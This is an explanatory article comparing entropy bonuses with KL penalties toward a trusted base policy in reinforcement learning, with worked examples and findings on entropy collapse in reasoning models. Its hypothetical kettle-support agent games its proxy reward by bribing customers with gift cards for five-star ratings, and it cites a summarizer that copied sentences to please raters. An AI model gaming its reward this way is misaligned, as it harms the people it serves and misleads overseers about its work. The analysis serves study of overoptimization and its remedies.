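# Entropy bonuses versus anchoring to a trusted base policy

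## What do an entropy bonus and an anchor to a base policy reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, or agent, by shifting its behaviour towards whatever a person or a program scores well. Without a constraint, training pushes the agent towards the single behaviour with the highest score. Engineers often weaken that push by adding a second term to the score. An entropy bonus adds points for random behaviour. An anchor subtracts points for behaviour that departs from a fixed reference, such as the way people already do the job. The formulas for the two terms are nearly the same, and both terms leave the agent acting somewhat at random. However, only the anchor lets people choose which behaviour the agent is pulled towards.

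Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to answer customers who report a faulty kettle. The agent can talk the customer through a repair or send a refund. Its policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each situation, so π(refund) = 0.1 means that it refunds one such customer in ten. The shop wants working kettles, contented customers and a solvent business. These goals make up the true utility of the agent's behaviour, which the shop can't measure directly. Instead, it trains the agent to raise the star rating that customers leave after the chat. This rating is a proxy reward, a score used in training that only approximates what people want.

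Over the ordinary range of behaviour, ratings and true utility rise together, because rude or useless replies get few stars. Near the highest ratings, they diverge. For example, giving everybody a refund gets excellent ratings but ruins the shop. Searching hard for high ratings tends to find behaviour that is rated too generously, because such behaviour is among the highest scoring. Overoptimization means raising the proxy reward, here the rating, past the point where true utility starts to fall.

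Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found a gap of this kind in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a language model to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, using a proxy reward from a second network trained on 60,000 human comparisons to predict which of four summaries a rater would pick. The summarizer copied whole sentences 71% of the time for the Reddit posts and 98% of the time for the news. Raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. Copied sentences usually stay true, and the researchers judged 26 of 30 post summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries accurate. But they had wanted a better notion of quality than copying, and they suspected that some raters were using copying as a quick check for accuracy.

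A goal can also cause trouble when the score contains no error. An agent might be given the task of painting one car pink, with a score of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. After it paints one car, its expected score is perhaps 0.999, because the paint may peel or the camera that checked it may be faulty. Painting a second car or posting a guard over the first might raise that to 0.9999. A maximizer prefers the higher score, and there is always another precaution it can take. Mild optimization (also "soft optimization") means pursuing a goal without pushing it to extremes, so a mild optimizer would paint the car and stop. An instruction to accept any plan with an expected score above 0.95 would allow this but not ensure it, because the extreme plans score above 0.95 too.

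### Measuring randomness and departure

Expected reward alone gives an agent no reason to randomize, because moving probability from a lower-scoring action to a higher-scoring one always raises expected reward. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) states that when the agent can observe its whole situation, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. An objective must include something besides expected reward to favor randomness for its own sake.

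Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

where the sum runs over the available actions a. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the kettle agent repairs and refunds equally often, its entropy is −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.5 log 0.5) = 0.693 nats, the largest value that two actions allow. A policy that gives every available action the same probability is the uniform policy, and it always has the highest entropy. If the agent repairs nine times in ten, the figure drops to 0.325 nats, and if it always repairs, to zero. An agent that *refunds* nine times in ten also has an entropy of 0.325. The formula contains the probabilities and nothing about what the actions do.

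The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, needs a second policy for comparison. Call it the base policy, π0: the fixed reference behaviour from which departures cost something. Say that the shop's human staff repaired nine times in ten and refunded once, and that the shop takes their habits as π0. The divergence is

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) log [π(a)/π0(a)].

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable an action is under the new policy as under the base policy. KL divergence is the average of this ratio's logarithm over the actions the new policy takes. An agent that chooses refunds and repairs equally often is 5 times as likely as the staff to refund and 0.56 times as likely to repair, so its divergence is 0.5 log 5 + 0.5 log 0.56, or about 0.51 nats. An agent that behaves exactly like the staff has a divergence of zero. One that refunds nine times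 in ten has a divergence of 1.76 nats, although its entropy equals the staff's. If the staff never took a certain action, any positive probability of taking it makes the divergence infinite.

An anchor is any penalty or limit on departure from a base policy, π0. The usual form is the KL penalty. Another is the quantilizer, an agent that samples from the top fraction q of the base policy's choices, ranked by proxy reward. The base policy doesn't have to be good, and the same math works even if π0 is a coin flip. A trusted policy is one that we have reason to believe rarely causes the harms in question. The staff's habits may qualify if the shop has years of records and is still in business.

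### The two objectives and their solutions

With an entropy bonus, training looks for the policy that maximizes

expected reward + α H(π),

and with a KL penalty, the policy that maximizes

expected reward − β KL(π‖π0).

The coefficients α and β are temperatures. They set how much the added term counts against reward. For a single decision, both problems have exact solutions. Under the entropy bonus,

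π(a) is proportional to exp(r(a)/α),

and under the KL penalty,

π(a) is proportional to π0(a) exp(r(a)/β),

where r(a) is the reward for action a. In both formulas a better score multiplies an action's weight. Under the bonus every action starts from equal weight, and under the penalty each starts from its probability in the base policy.

Suppose a refund earns a proxy reward of 1 and a repair earns 0, and π0 is still the staff's habits, with probabilities of 0.1 for a refund and 0.9 for a repair. At a temperature of 1, the reward multiplies the weight of a refund by e, about 2.72. The entropy bonus then gives odds of 2.72 to 1 in favour of refunds, while the KL penalty gives odds of 0.1 × 2.72 to 0.9, or roughly 3 to 10. The same calculation at other temperatures gives the following shares of refunds.

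| Temperature (α or β) | Refunds with entropy bonus | Refunds with KL penalty to staff habits |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 45% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 5 | 55% | 12% |
| very large | 50% | 10% |

As either temperature goes to zero, the added term stops mattering and the agent simply maximizes the proxy. With the KL penalty, it does so only among actions that the base policy sometimes takes. As the temperature goes to infinity, reward stops mattering. The entropy bonus then leads to the uniform policy, which here refunds half of all customers because the agent has two options, while the KL penalty leads to the base policy. The difference is starker for a language model. The one that Ziegler and colleagues trained chose each piece of text from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its uniform policy would produce gibberish, while its base policy wrote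 passable English.

Practitioners usually set the coefficient between the extremes. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes tuning the entropy term until the agent neither settled on a fixed choice nor kept acting uniformly at random. For the KL version, *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) describes a range from a perfectly rational agent to one that acts on its prior policy. Some papers use the inverse of the temperature, so a large coefficient means strong optimization.

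Most tasks involve a series of decisions, and the solutions have the same form as for a single decision. The agent receives the bonus or penalty at every step, and the exponent contains the action's long-run value, including future bonuses or penalties, instead of its immediate reward. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) gives this form for the KL penalty.

### Where the two terms came from

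Entropy bonuses were introduced to stop agents from settling on one action too early, since an agent that stops trying the others may never discover that one of them is better. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added the policy's entropy to their training objective for this reason and credited the technique to Williams and Peng (1991). The 2016 algorithm was a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the action probabilities directly to raise expected reward.

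Maximum entropy reinforcement learning went further and made randomness part of the goal. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) trains a policy to maximize the sum of reward and entropy over a whole task. Its framework goes back to work by Ziebart and others in 2008. The entropy term is meant to widen exploration and produce policies that keep several good ways of doing the job instead of committing to one.

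The KL penalty entered control theory for mathematical convenience. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov penalized a controller for changing how a system would behave if left alone. Measuring that change by KL divergence let him write the best control in closed form and turned a nonlinear equation into a linear one. His later paper, *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009), gives the example of a fair coin that the controller can bias. Heads carries a penalty of 1, and biasing the coin adds a penalty equal to the KL divergence from a fair coin. The total penalty is lowest, at 0.38, when the chance of heads is 27%. Forcing tails every time would raise it to 0.69, all from the KL term. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, named this family of problems KL control.

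In Todorov's discrete problems, the default was usually a random walk, and trust played no part in choosing it. Research on bounded rationality, which studies decisions made with limited time and computation, interpreted the same formula differently. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015), the base policy is what an agent would choose before deliberating, and the divergence represents the effort of deliberating to reach a better choice. The paper's simulation started from a uniform choice among a million options.

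For language models, the base policy is a model that has already learned to imitate human text, and a penalty keeps further training by reward from moving it too far from that starting point. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) traces this practice to work by Jaques and colleagues in 2017 and 2019, under the names "conservative fine-tuning" and "KL-control". Ziegler and colleagues adopted the method and listed several purposes for the penalty: it served as an entropy bonus, kept the model within the range where the learned reward was still valid, and, in tasks where raters judged only style, kept the text coherent and on topic. For some of these style tasks, they adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at 10 nats for cheerful prose and 6 nats for vivid description.

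Their copying summarizer also had a KL penalty, with β fixed at 0.03 for the Reddit posts and 0.1 for the news articles. The penalty limited how far the model could move from its base policy, but the raters' preferences still determined the direction.

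## How are the two formulas related, and where do they part?

An entropy bonus is itself an anchor, and its base policy is uniform choice. Let u be the uniform policy over n actions, so that u(a) = 1/n. The divergence of any policy π from u is

KL(π‖u) = Σ π(a) log [π(a)/(1/n)] = Σ π(a) log π(a) + log n.

The sum on the right is the entropy with its sign reversed, so

H(π) = log n − KL(π‖u).

Substituting this into the entropy objective gives

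expected reward − α KL(π‖u) + α log n.

In a single decision, α log n is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. Rewarding an agent by α for each nat of entropy is therefore equivalent to penalizing it by α for each nat of divergence from uniform choice. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) presents both terms and gives the same solution for each.

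So the entropy bonus pulls the agent towards a reference policy, but that policy chooses each action uniformly at random, and no one would pick it on its merits.

### A worked example with three actions

Suppose the kettle agent now has three ways to handle a complaint. The ordinary job is to follow the standard repair script, and the better job adds a careful diagnosis. The third action is an exploit, which scores well only because of a flaw in the proxy. In this case, the agent offers the customer a gift card in return for five stars. The staff have done this about once in 10,000 complaints, and it does the shop great harm.

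| Action | Base probability | Proxy reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary job | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Better job | 0.0999 | 2 | 2 |
| Exploit | 0.0001 | 4 | −100 |

At a temperature of 2, the reward multiplies the three weights by exp(0.5), exp(1) and exp(2), or 1.65, 2.72 and 7.39. The entropy bonus starts from equal weights, so the exploit's share is 7.39/11.76, or 63%. The KL penalty starts from the base probabilities, which reduces that share to 0.00074/1.756, or 0.04%.

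| Policy | Ordinary job | Better job | Exploit | Entropy (nats) | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.33 | 1.09 |
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 84% | 15% | 0.04% | 0.43 | 1.11 |
| Entropy bonus, α = 2 | 14% | 23% | 63% | 0.91 | −62 |
| Uniform policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.10 | −32 |

The safer of the two trained agents is the less random, with an entropy of 0.43 nats against the other's 0.91. It also does slightly better than the staff, because it does the better job more often and the gain from this outweighs the loss from its extra exploits.

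A larger entropy bonus makes the agent take the exploit less often, but never less than 33% of the time. At α = 10 the rate is still 39%. The exploit has the highest proxy reward, and even an infinite bonus can only cancel that advantage. Raising β brings the KL agent's rate down towards the staff's 0.01%, but a small β doesn't protect against the exploit. At β = 0.2, the KL agent takes it 95% of the time.

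He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a paper on training image generators, wrote the KL solution as a rule about odds. For any two actions a and b,

π(a)/π(b) = [π0(a)/π0(b)] × exp([r(a) − r(b)]/β).

The staff's odds of choosing the exploit over the ordinary job are 1 to 9,000. The exploit's 3-point lead in proxy reward multiplies those odds by exp(1.5), about 4.5, which gives roughly 1 to 2,000. At this temperature, the exploit would need a lead of about 18 points to become as likely as the ordinary job. He and colleagues pointed out that the proxy reward alone sets the odds between two outputs when their base probabilities are equal. With an entropy bonus, this is true of every pair of actions.

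They also objected to the anchor. If two outputs earn the same reward and the base policy rarely produces one of them, the trained model will rarely produce it either, however good it is. This happens to a mild degree in the example, where the KL agent does the better job 15% of the time and the entropy agent 23%, although an agent that always did it would have a true utility of 2.

### Splitting the KL penalty in two

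The identity can also be run in the other direction, to find the entropy bonus inside the KL penalty. Writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference gives

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) log π(a) − Σ π(a) log π0(a).

The first sum is again the entropy with its sign reversed. The KL objective is therefore equal to

expected value of [r(a) + β log π0(a)] + β H(π).

In other words, an agent with a KL penalty is an agent with an entropy bonus and a different reward. For each action, the new reward adds β times the log of the base probability. This addition is never positive, and it gets more negative as the action gets rarer in the base policy. With β = 2 the rewards in the example become:

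| Action | Proxy reward | β log π0(a) | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary job | 1 | −0.21 | 0.79 |
| Better job | 2 | −4.61 | −2.61 |
| Exploit | 4 | −18.42 | −14.42 |

An entropy bonus at temperature 2 on the adjusted rewards gives exactly the KL agent's policy.

Only the log-probability part depends on which behaviour people trust. Entropy stays the same when actions swap probabilities. Suppose the KL agent's policy has two probabilities swapped, so that it takes the exploit 84% of the time and does the ordinary job 0.04% of the time. Its entropy is still 0.43 nats, but its expected true utility falls from 1.11 to −84. Its divergence from the staff's habits rises from 0.015 nats to 7.7, and all of that rise comes from the log-probability part. If the base policy is uniform, log π0(a) equals −log n for every action, so the log-probability part is constant and only the entropy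 bonus is left.

Nothing in β log π0(a) refers to true utility, however, which is why the better job loses 4.61 points for being uncommon.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) suggested a way to interpret the log-probability part in *Residual Policy Gradient*. Suppose the base policy came from earlier training with an entropy bonus at the same temperature. In a single decision, β log π0(a) is then the reward from that training, up to a constant, and the KL agent is maximizing the old reward plus the new one. On this reading, the staff behave as if the ordinary job were worth 18.2 points more than the exploit, and the proxy's 3 points are a small correction. This interpretation requires the base policy to be optimal for some reward at a known temperature. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that this often fails in practice, and they gave the two parts separate coefficients in their experiments.

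The split also makes it possible to work out what happens when an engineer adds an entropy bonus on top of an anchor. The solution is

π(a) proportional to π0(a)^(β/(α+β)) × exp(r(a)/(α+β)).

The exponent on π0(a) is now less than 1, which flattens the base policy and makes rare actions more common. This extra randomness weakens the anchor. With α and β both at 2, the exploit's share rises from 0.04% to 1.5%, and the expected true utility drops from 1.11 to −0.26.

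Without the entropy term, the agent would maximize the adjusted reward by doing the ordinary job every time. The entropy term lets it sometimes do the better job, but also leaves a small chance that it will use the exploit.

### How the count of actions changes the uniform policy

A uniform policy is defined only relative to a list of actions, so changing the list can change the entropy agent's behavior even when the rewards and consequences stay the same. Suppose the programmer lists the gift-card offer eight times, once for each brand of card. Eight of the ten actions are now the exploit, so the uniform policy takes it 80% of the time instead of 33%, and the entropy agent at temperature 2 takes it 93% of the time instead of 63%. If the programmer had instead listed eight versions of the repair script and one gift card, the entropy agent would take the exploit 32% of the time.

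Anchoring gives the exploit the same probability for all these lists. The staff offered gift cards once in 10,000 complaints, so the eight versions share a base probability of 0.0001. Each version's weight is its share multiplied by exp(2), and the eight weights add up to the original weight. The agent still takes the exploit 0.04% of the time, even if the staff preferred some brands to others. The base probabilities come from behaviour, and relabelling an action doesn't make anybody do it more often. If a programmer gave each brand its own 0.0001, the base policy would offer gift cards eight times as often as the staff did.

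Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, studied duplicate actions as an obstacle to exploration. In their simplest case, two of an agent's three actions lead to the same place, and the policy with the highest entropy goes there two-thirds of the time. They proposed rewarding the entropy of where the agent ends up instead of what it does. When actions have fixed results, this amounts to merging the duplicates before measuring entropy. Their method finds duplicates by learning to infer which actions could have produced an observed change.

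Merging would bring the uniform kettle agent from 80% back to 33%, but no lower. It also requires deciding which results count as the same. Two brands of gift card leave different entries in the shop's accounts, so a program that compares the records might count them as different results.

In a task with several steps, the number of actions in each state can also affect which states the agent visits, because the term α log n is constant only if every state offers the same number. Mohammadpour and colleagues described an agent that can finish at once or move to a second state with n ways of finishing, where every route earns the same reward. With an entropy bonus, the agent finishes at once with a probability of only 1/(n+1), because the second state offers more entropy to collect. If that state has nine options, the probability is 10%. With a KL penalty towards the uniform policy, it would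 be 50%, because a state with more options no longer earns a larger bonus. The entropy bonus and the KL penalty therefore have the same effect within each state but can lead the agent to different states.

The effect can be large enough to stop an agent from doing its job. In another test by Mohammadpour and colleagues, an agent lost one point per step until it reached the far corner of a grid. A grid with d dimensions allowed 2d moves, and the temperature was 0.4. The journeys became very long once the grid had more than six dimensions. Moving at random earns a bonus of 0.4 × log(2d) per step, which is 0.99 for six dimensions and 1.06 for seven, so from seven onwards the bonus exceeds the one-point penalty. To correct this, the researchers divided the temperature by log n in each state, where n is the number of available actions, so that the largest possible bonus is the same everywhere.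 This also helped in a task where an agent assembled molecules from fragments. The ordinary entropy bonus had drawn the agent towards partial molecules with many possible additions, and the corrected version found molecules with a higher median reward.

Dividing by log n controls the size of the entropy bonus, but the bonus still pulls the policy toward equal probability for everything on the list.

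### Tokens and whole answers

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, so its policy can be uniform in at least two ways, over each next token or over whole answers. Suppose a model can answer "No" and stop, or begin with "Yes" and then choose among nine endings. Choosing each token uniformly gives "No" a probability of 50%, while choosing uniformly among the ten whole answers gives it 10%.

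The training method determines which of these an entropy bonus favours. Wang and colleagues noted that older policy-gradient methods, including the 2016 algorithm by Mnih and colleagues, credit an action only with the entropy of its own step. With equal rewards, that leads to 50% in the example. Maximum entropy methods also credit an action with the entropy it makes available later, which leads to 10%.

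A KL penalty doesn't have this ambiguity. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a penalty charged at every token adds up to a penalty on the whole answer. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2025) proved the general result in *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL*. If the total reward depends only on the finished output x, the best policy produces x with probability proportional to π0(x) exp(r(x)/β). A base model that says "No" 95% of the time will therefore keep doing so when all answers earn equal rewards, however many endings "Yes" has.

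If the reward doesn't meet the condition, training with a KL penalty can miss parts of the intended distribution. Other researchers had reported this failure in a test with 25 clusters of points, and Deleu and colleagues traced it to the reward. After they corrected the reward, a standard algorithm with a KL penalty recovered the intended distribution.

When objects can be built in more than one order, an entropy bonus biases the agent toward those with more possible orders. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024) describe an example with three molecules in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*. The agent can reach one of the molecules by two routes and the others by one route each. If all three are equally good, a fair sampler would produce each a third of the time. An agent trained with the entropy bonus produces the two-route molecule half the time, because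 it gives equal probability to each of the four routes.

Their correction adds α log PB to the reward, where PB is the probability of a route given the finished object, under any rule that divides probability among the object's routes. If the molecule has two equally likely routes, PB is 1/2 for each, so the correction halves each route's weight and the molecule's total weight is correct. The log-probability part of a KL penalty has the same form. Both add the log of a probability to the reward to remove the influence of an accidental count.

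A model can produce each exact sequence of tokens in only one way, but many sequences mean the same thing. It can offer a gift card in thousands of wordings, for example, and an entropy bonus treats each wording as a separate option. An anchor instead depends on the total probability that the base model gives to such offers, in any wording.

The same gap between tokens and answers appears when people adjust a model's randomness after training. The usual method raises each token's probability to some power and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model begins with A 60% of the time and then picks evenly among ten endings, and otherwise begins with B, which has one ending. Squaring the probabilities of the first token raises A to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers raises B to 82%, because each answer that begins with A had only a 6% chance. *On the Entropy Calibration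 of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) explains that practitioners don't use the whole-answer version because it requires summing over every possible answer, which is intractable.

### Continuous actions

When an action is a continuous quantity, such as a speed or a sum of money, the standard formula for entropy uses an integral over the probability density instead of a sum, and the result depends on the units. Suppose the kettle agent chooses the value of a gift card, anywhere from £1 to £100. The entropy of a uniform choice is log 99, or 4.6 nats, in pounds and log 9,900, or 9.2 nats, in pence, and it is negative in thousands of pounds.

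For a single decision, measuring the action in pence instead of pounds adds the same constant to every policy's entropy, so the best policy doesn't change. The units matter when a method uses an absolute level of entropy. The soft actor-critic algorithm, for example, can set its own temperature by targeting an entropy of −1 nat per dimension of the action. Mohammadpour and colleagues considered an action that ranges from −0.005 to 0.005. Its entropy can't exceed log 0.01, or about −4.6 nats, so the algorithm can't reach the target and keeps raising the temperature without limit. In their experiments with simulated robots, temperatures raised in this way caused learning to fail.

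A change of scale that stretches some parts of the range more than others changes which policy is uniform. If the agent chooses uniformly in pounds, 51% of its gift cards are worth more than £50. If it chooses uniformly on a logarithmic scale, where £1 to £10 is as big a step as £10 to £100, only 15% are. Each policy maximizes entropy on its own scale. The KL divergence avoids this problem because it contains a ratio of two densities, and any change of scale multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels.

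The physicist Edwin Jaynes met this difficulty in statistics, where he wanted a rule for assigning probabilities from limited information. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, argued that the usual integral was the wrong extension of entropy to continuous quantities. He started from a list of discrete points, let the points become ever denser, and arrived at

Hc = −∫ p(x) log [p(x)/m(x)] dx,

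where m(x) is proportional to the density of the points. The distribution that maximizes Hc, given the average values of some functions of x, is m(x) multiplied by an exponential of those functions. If m is a probability density, Hc is the KL divergence from m with its sign reversed, and the solution has the form of the anchored policy, with m in the place of π0. Jaynes was explicit that the conclusions depend on which measure m one adopts.

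He thought the discrete case was close to settled, since the problem specifies the points. The example of the eight gift cards suggests that this is too confident when a programmer writes the list, because giving every entry equal weight is also a choice of m.

Jaynes chose m to represent complete ignorance. He required m to stay the same under any change to the problem that would leave an ignorant person's position the same. For a positive quantity whose scale is unknown, this makes m uniform in the quantity's logarithm. A shop with years of records isn't ignorant in this sense, so it can use what its staff paid out as m.

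## What is an entropy bonus good for?

An entropy bonus pulls the agent towards uniform choice, but it can still help the agent explore during training and handle changes to the reward or the environment afterwards.

### How a policy stops finding better actions

In policy-gradient training, the agent samples some actions and the trainer scores them. An update then makes the actions that scored above average more likely and the other sampled actions less likely. An action that the agent doesn't sample gets no score, however good it is.

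Suppose the kettle agent starts out giving a rude reply 30% of the time (proxy reward 0), doing the ordinary job 65% of the time (reward 1) and doing the better job 5% of the time (reward 2). In a batch of eight complaints, it has a 34% chance of trying the better job at least once. If it doesn't, the ordinary job looks best. Suppose the update then multiplies the ordinary job's weight by e and divides the rude reply's weight by e. Because the probabilities must still add up to 1, the better job drops from 5% to 2.6%, even though the agent hasn't tried it. The chance that it appears in the next batch is now 19%, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to 8% after a similar update. Eventually the agent does the ordinary job nearly every time. All eight complaints then earn the same reward, and the updates stop.

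Entropy is the average of −log π(a), so the bonus acts like an extra reward of −α log π(a) for each action. An action with a probability of 1% earns an extra 4.6α, and one with a probability of 98% earns 0.02α. If the trainer computes the entropy from the full list of probabilities, the bonus raises the probability of the better job even in batches where the agent never tries it. But the bonus also keeps the agent from always choosing the better job. At α = 0.5, the policy with the highest total score chooses it 87% of the time and something worse the other 13%.

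Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, used the example of a cookie hidden in one of two jars to illustrate the value of trying every option. An agent that always opens the left jar will never find a cookie in the right one. They considered an agent that repeats the same policy until it succeeds. It needs the fewest tries on average if it chooses each option in proportion to the square root of that option's chance of being correct, and maximum entropy training on a suitable reward produces this policy. If the cookie has a 90% chance of being in the left jar, the agent should open that jar 75% of the time, and it will need 1.6 tries on average. This assumes that the agent can't remember which jars it has opened, since otherwise it would never need more than two tries.

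The same paper questioned whether exploration justifies the bonus. Ordinary reinforcement learning can also train stochastic policies, and many papers on maximum entropy methods trained a stochastic policy but tested a deterministic version of it.

### Entropy collapse in reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers often train them on problems where a program can check the final answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each problem and compares each one's reward with the group's average. During this training, the policy's entropy often falls quickly to near zero, which researchers call entropy collapse.

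In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed this in eleven models from four families, which they trained without a KL penalty. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. The researchers fitted R = −a exp(H) + b, where R is performance and H is entropy. If this relation holds, performance can't rise above b − a, its value when entropy reaches zero.

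Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, explained the fall with an approximate formula for the effect of one update:

change in entropy ∝ −Σ π(a)² A(a) L(a).

Here A(a) is the advantage, how far the action's reward exceeds the average, and L(a) is how far its log-probability exceeds the average. Reinforcing an action concentrates the policy if the action is already common and spreads it out if the action is rare. A pretrained model already tends to favour correct answers, so training mostly reinforces common actions.

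In one study, GRPO removed nearly 90% of the model's entropy, which made it harder for the model to learn something new. The researchers trained a model on competition mathematics and then on AppWorld, a benchmark that tests agents on tasks requiring software tools. After GRPO, the model did much worse on the second task than models that had kept their entropy. Reversing the order of the tasks gave the same result.

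Some remedies limit the size of the updates instead of adding a bonus. Many algorithms clip each update, typically removing the incentive to move a token's probability further once it reaches 0.8 or 1.2 times its previous value. A token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2% in one round, while a token at 80% can rise to 96%. The DAPO algorithm raises the upper limit to 1.28, which lets the probabilities of rare tokens rise further. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves, for random rewards, that the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, tuning the two limits prevented entropy collapse.

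Cui and colleagues looked for the few tokens where high probability and high advantage coincide most strongly, since these account for much of the loss of entropy. Their Clip-Cov method skips the updates for some of these tokens. Their KL-Cov method applies a KL penalty to them, and *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) gives a setting that penalizes only 0.02% of tokens. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running the team's code, KL-Cov averaged 40.6 across seven mathematics benchmarks against GRPO's 38.6 with a 7-billion-parameter model, and 52.2 against 45.8 with a 32-billion-parameter model. The KL penalty measures how far the model has moved from its state just before the update, so it slows the model's change without tying it to a fixed base policy.

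Part of the entropy collapse may come from rounding. Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits, which makes updates hit the upper clipping limit too often and the lower limit too rarely. After they corrected this and switched to a more precise number format, DAPO's entropy on AppWorld rose instead of collapsing. They suggested that some earlier reports of collapse were artefacts of low numerical precision.

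### Why a plain bonus fails over a large vocabulary

The obvious remedy is the entropy bonus itself, but it works badly for language models. Suppose a model chooses its next token from 100,000, of which ten make sense, and each sensible token is worth r more than each of the others. From the solution for the entropy bonus, the senseless tokens have a combined probability of

99,990 / (99,990 + 10 exp(r/α)).

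To keep this below 1%, r must be at least 13.8α. With only ten senseless tokens, 4.6α would be enough. Even 1% is too much for long answers, since a 100-token text would have only a 37% chance of containing no nonsense.

*Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an example of this in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Training was stable with an entropy coefficient of 0.001, but with 0.005 the entropy exploded at step 40. The model's probabilities for its first token became almost uniform over the vocabulary, and it wrote meaningless text. Each odd token also makes the next one harder to predict, so the disorder grows as the answer gets longer.

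Their remedy, SIREN, restricts the bonus in two ways. At each position, it finds the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total p, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and measures entropy within that set only. It then drops most positions and keeps those with the highest entropy. These tend to be words such as "Then", where the argument can go in different directions, while most other tokens complete a phrase. SIREN also penalizes the squared difference between the measured entropy and its value at the start of training, instead of maximizing entropy.

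The researchers compared several methods on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for single answers and for a majority vote over several answers.

| Training method | Single answer | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.3 | 39.9 |
| Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO | 44.2 | 48.7 |
| Plain entropy bonus | 44.5 | 49.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 43.0 | 48.2 |
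| KL-Cov | 44.5 | 49.5 |
| SIREN | 46.1 | 54.6 |

The plain bonus added at most half a point, while SIREN added 1.9 points for single answers and 5.9 for majority votes. Clip-Cov did slightly worse here than training without it, although it beat GRPO in Cui and colleagues' tests. The ranking of these methods seems to depend on the set-up.

Kang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Regularizing Activation*, also avoided raising the entropy of every token. They argued that most tokens are nearly determined by what comes before, so forcing all of them to be uncertain can corrupt the whole response. Their method takes the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and adjusts the updates to keep their average entropy above a floor. It raised a GRPO-trained model's score by 9.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and by 37.4% on the 2025 edition.

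These fixes bring a reference distribution back into the entropy bonus. If SIREN's set contains k tokens, the entropy within it is log k minus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution over those tokens. The reference policy is therefore uniform over the tokens that are already plausible under the model, rather than over the whole vocabulary. The model learned which tokens are plausible mostly from human text.

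This is still a weak anchor. SIREN computes the set from the model in training, so the set changes as the model does. The set also restricts only the bonus. For the kettle agent that starts from the staff's habits, with p = 0.95, the set would contain the ordinary job and the better job, and the gift-card offer would earn no bonus. But the offer would still earn its proxy reward of 4, and if training made it common enough, it would enter the set.

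The entropy target also weakly ties the model to its starting point. Petrenko and colleagues used a similar target, doubling their coefficient when entropy fell below its initial value and halving it when entropy rose above that value. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tests a bonus that adjusts itself to keep entropy above 0.3657, the model's average on 1,000 training prompts before training. These targets match how random the starting model was, but not which tokens it preferred.

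### When more entropy helps

Losing entropy can be a sign of learning. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, split the entropy of a model's whole answers into three parts:

H(answer) = H(correct or not) + p H(answer | correct) + (1 − p) H(answer | wrong),

where p is the probability of a correct answer. Suppose a model is right half the time, and divides its correct answers evenly between two solutions and its wrong answers evenly among 1,000 mistakes. Its entropy is 0.69 + 0.35 + 3.45, or 4.49 nats. If it learns to be right every time and still uses both solutions equally, its entropy is 0.69 nats. It has lost 85% of its entropy and none of its useful variety.

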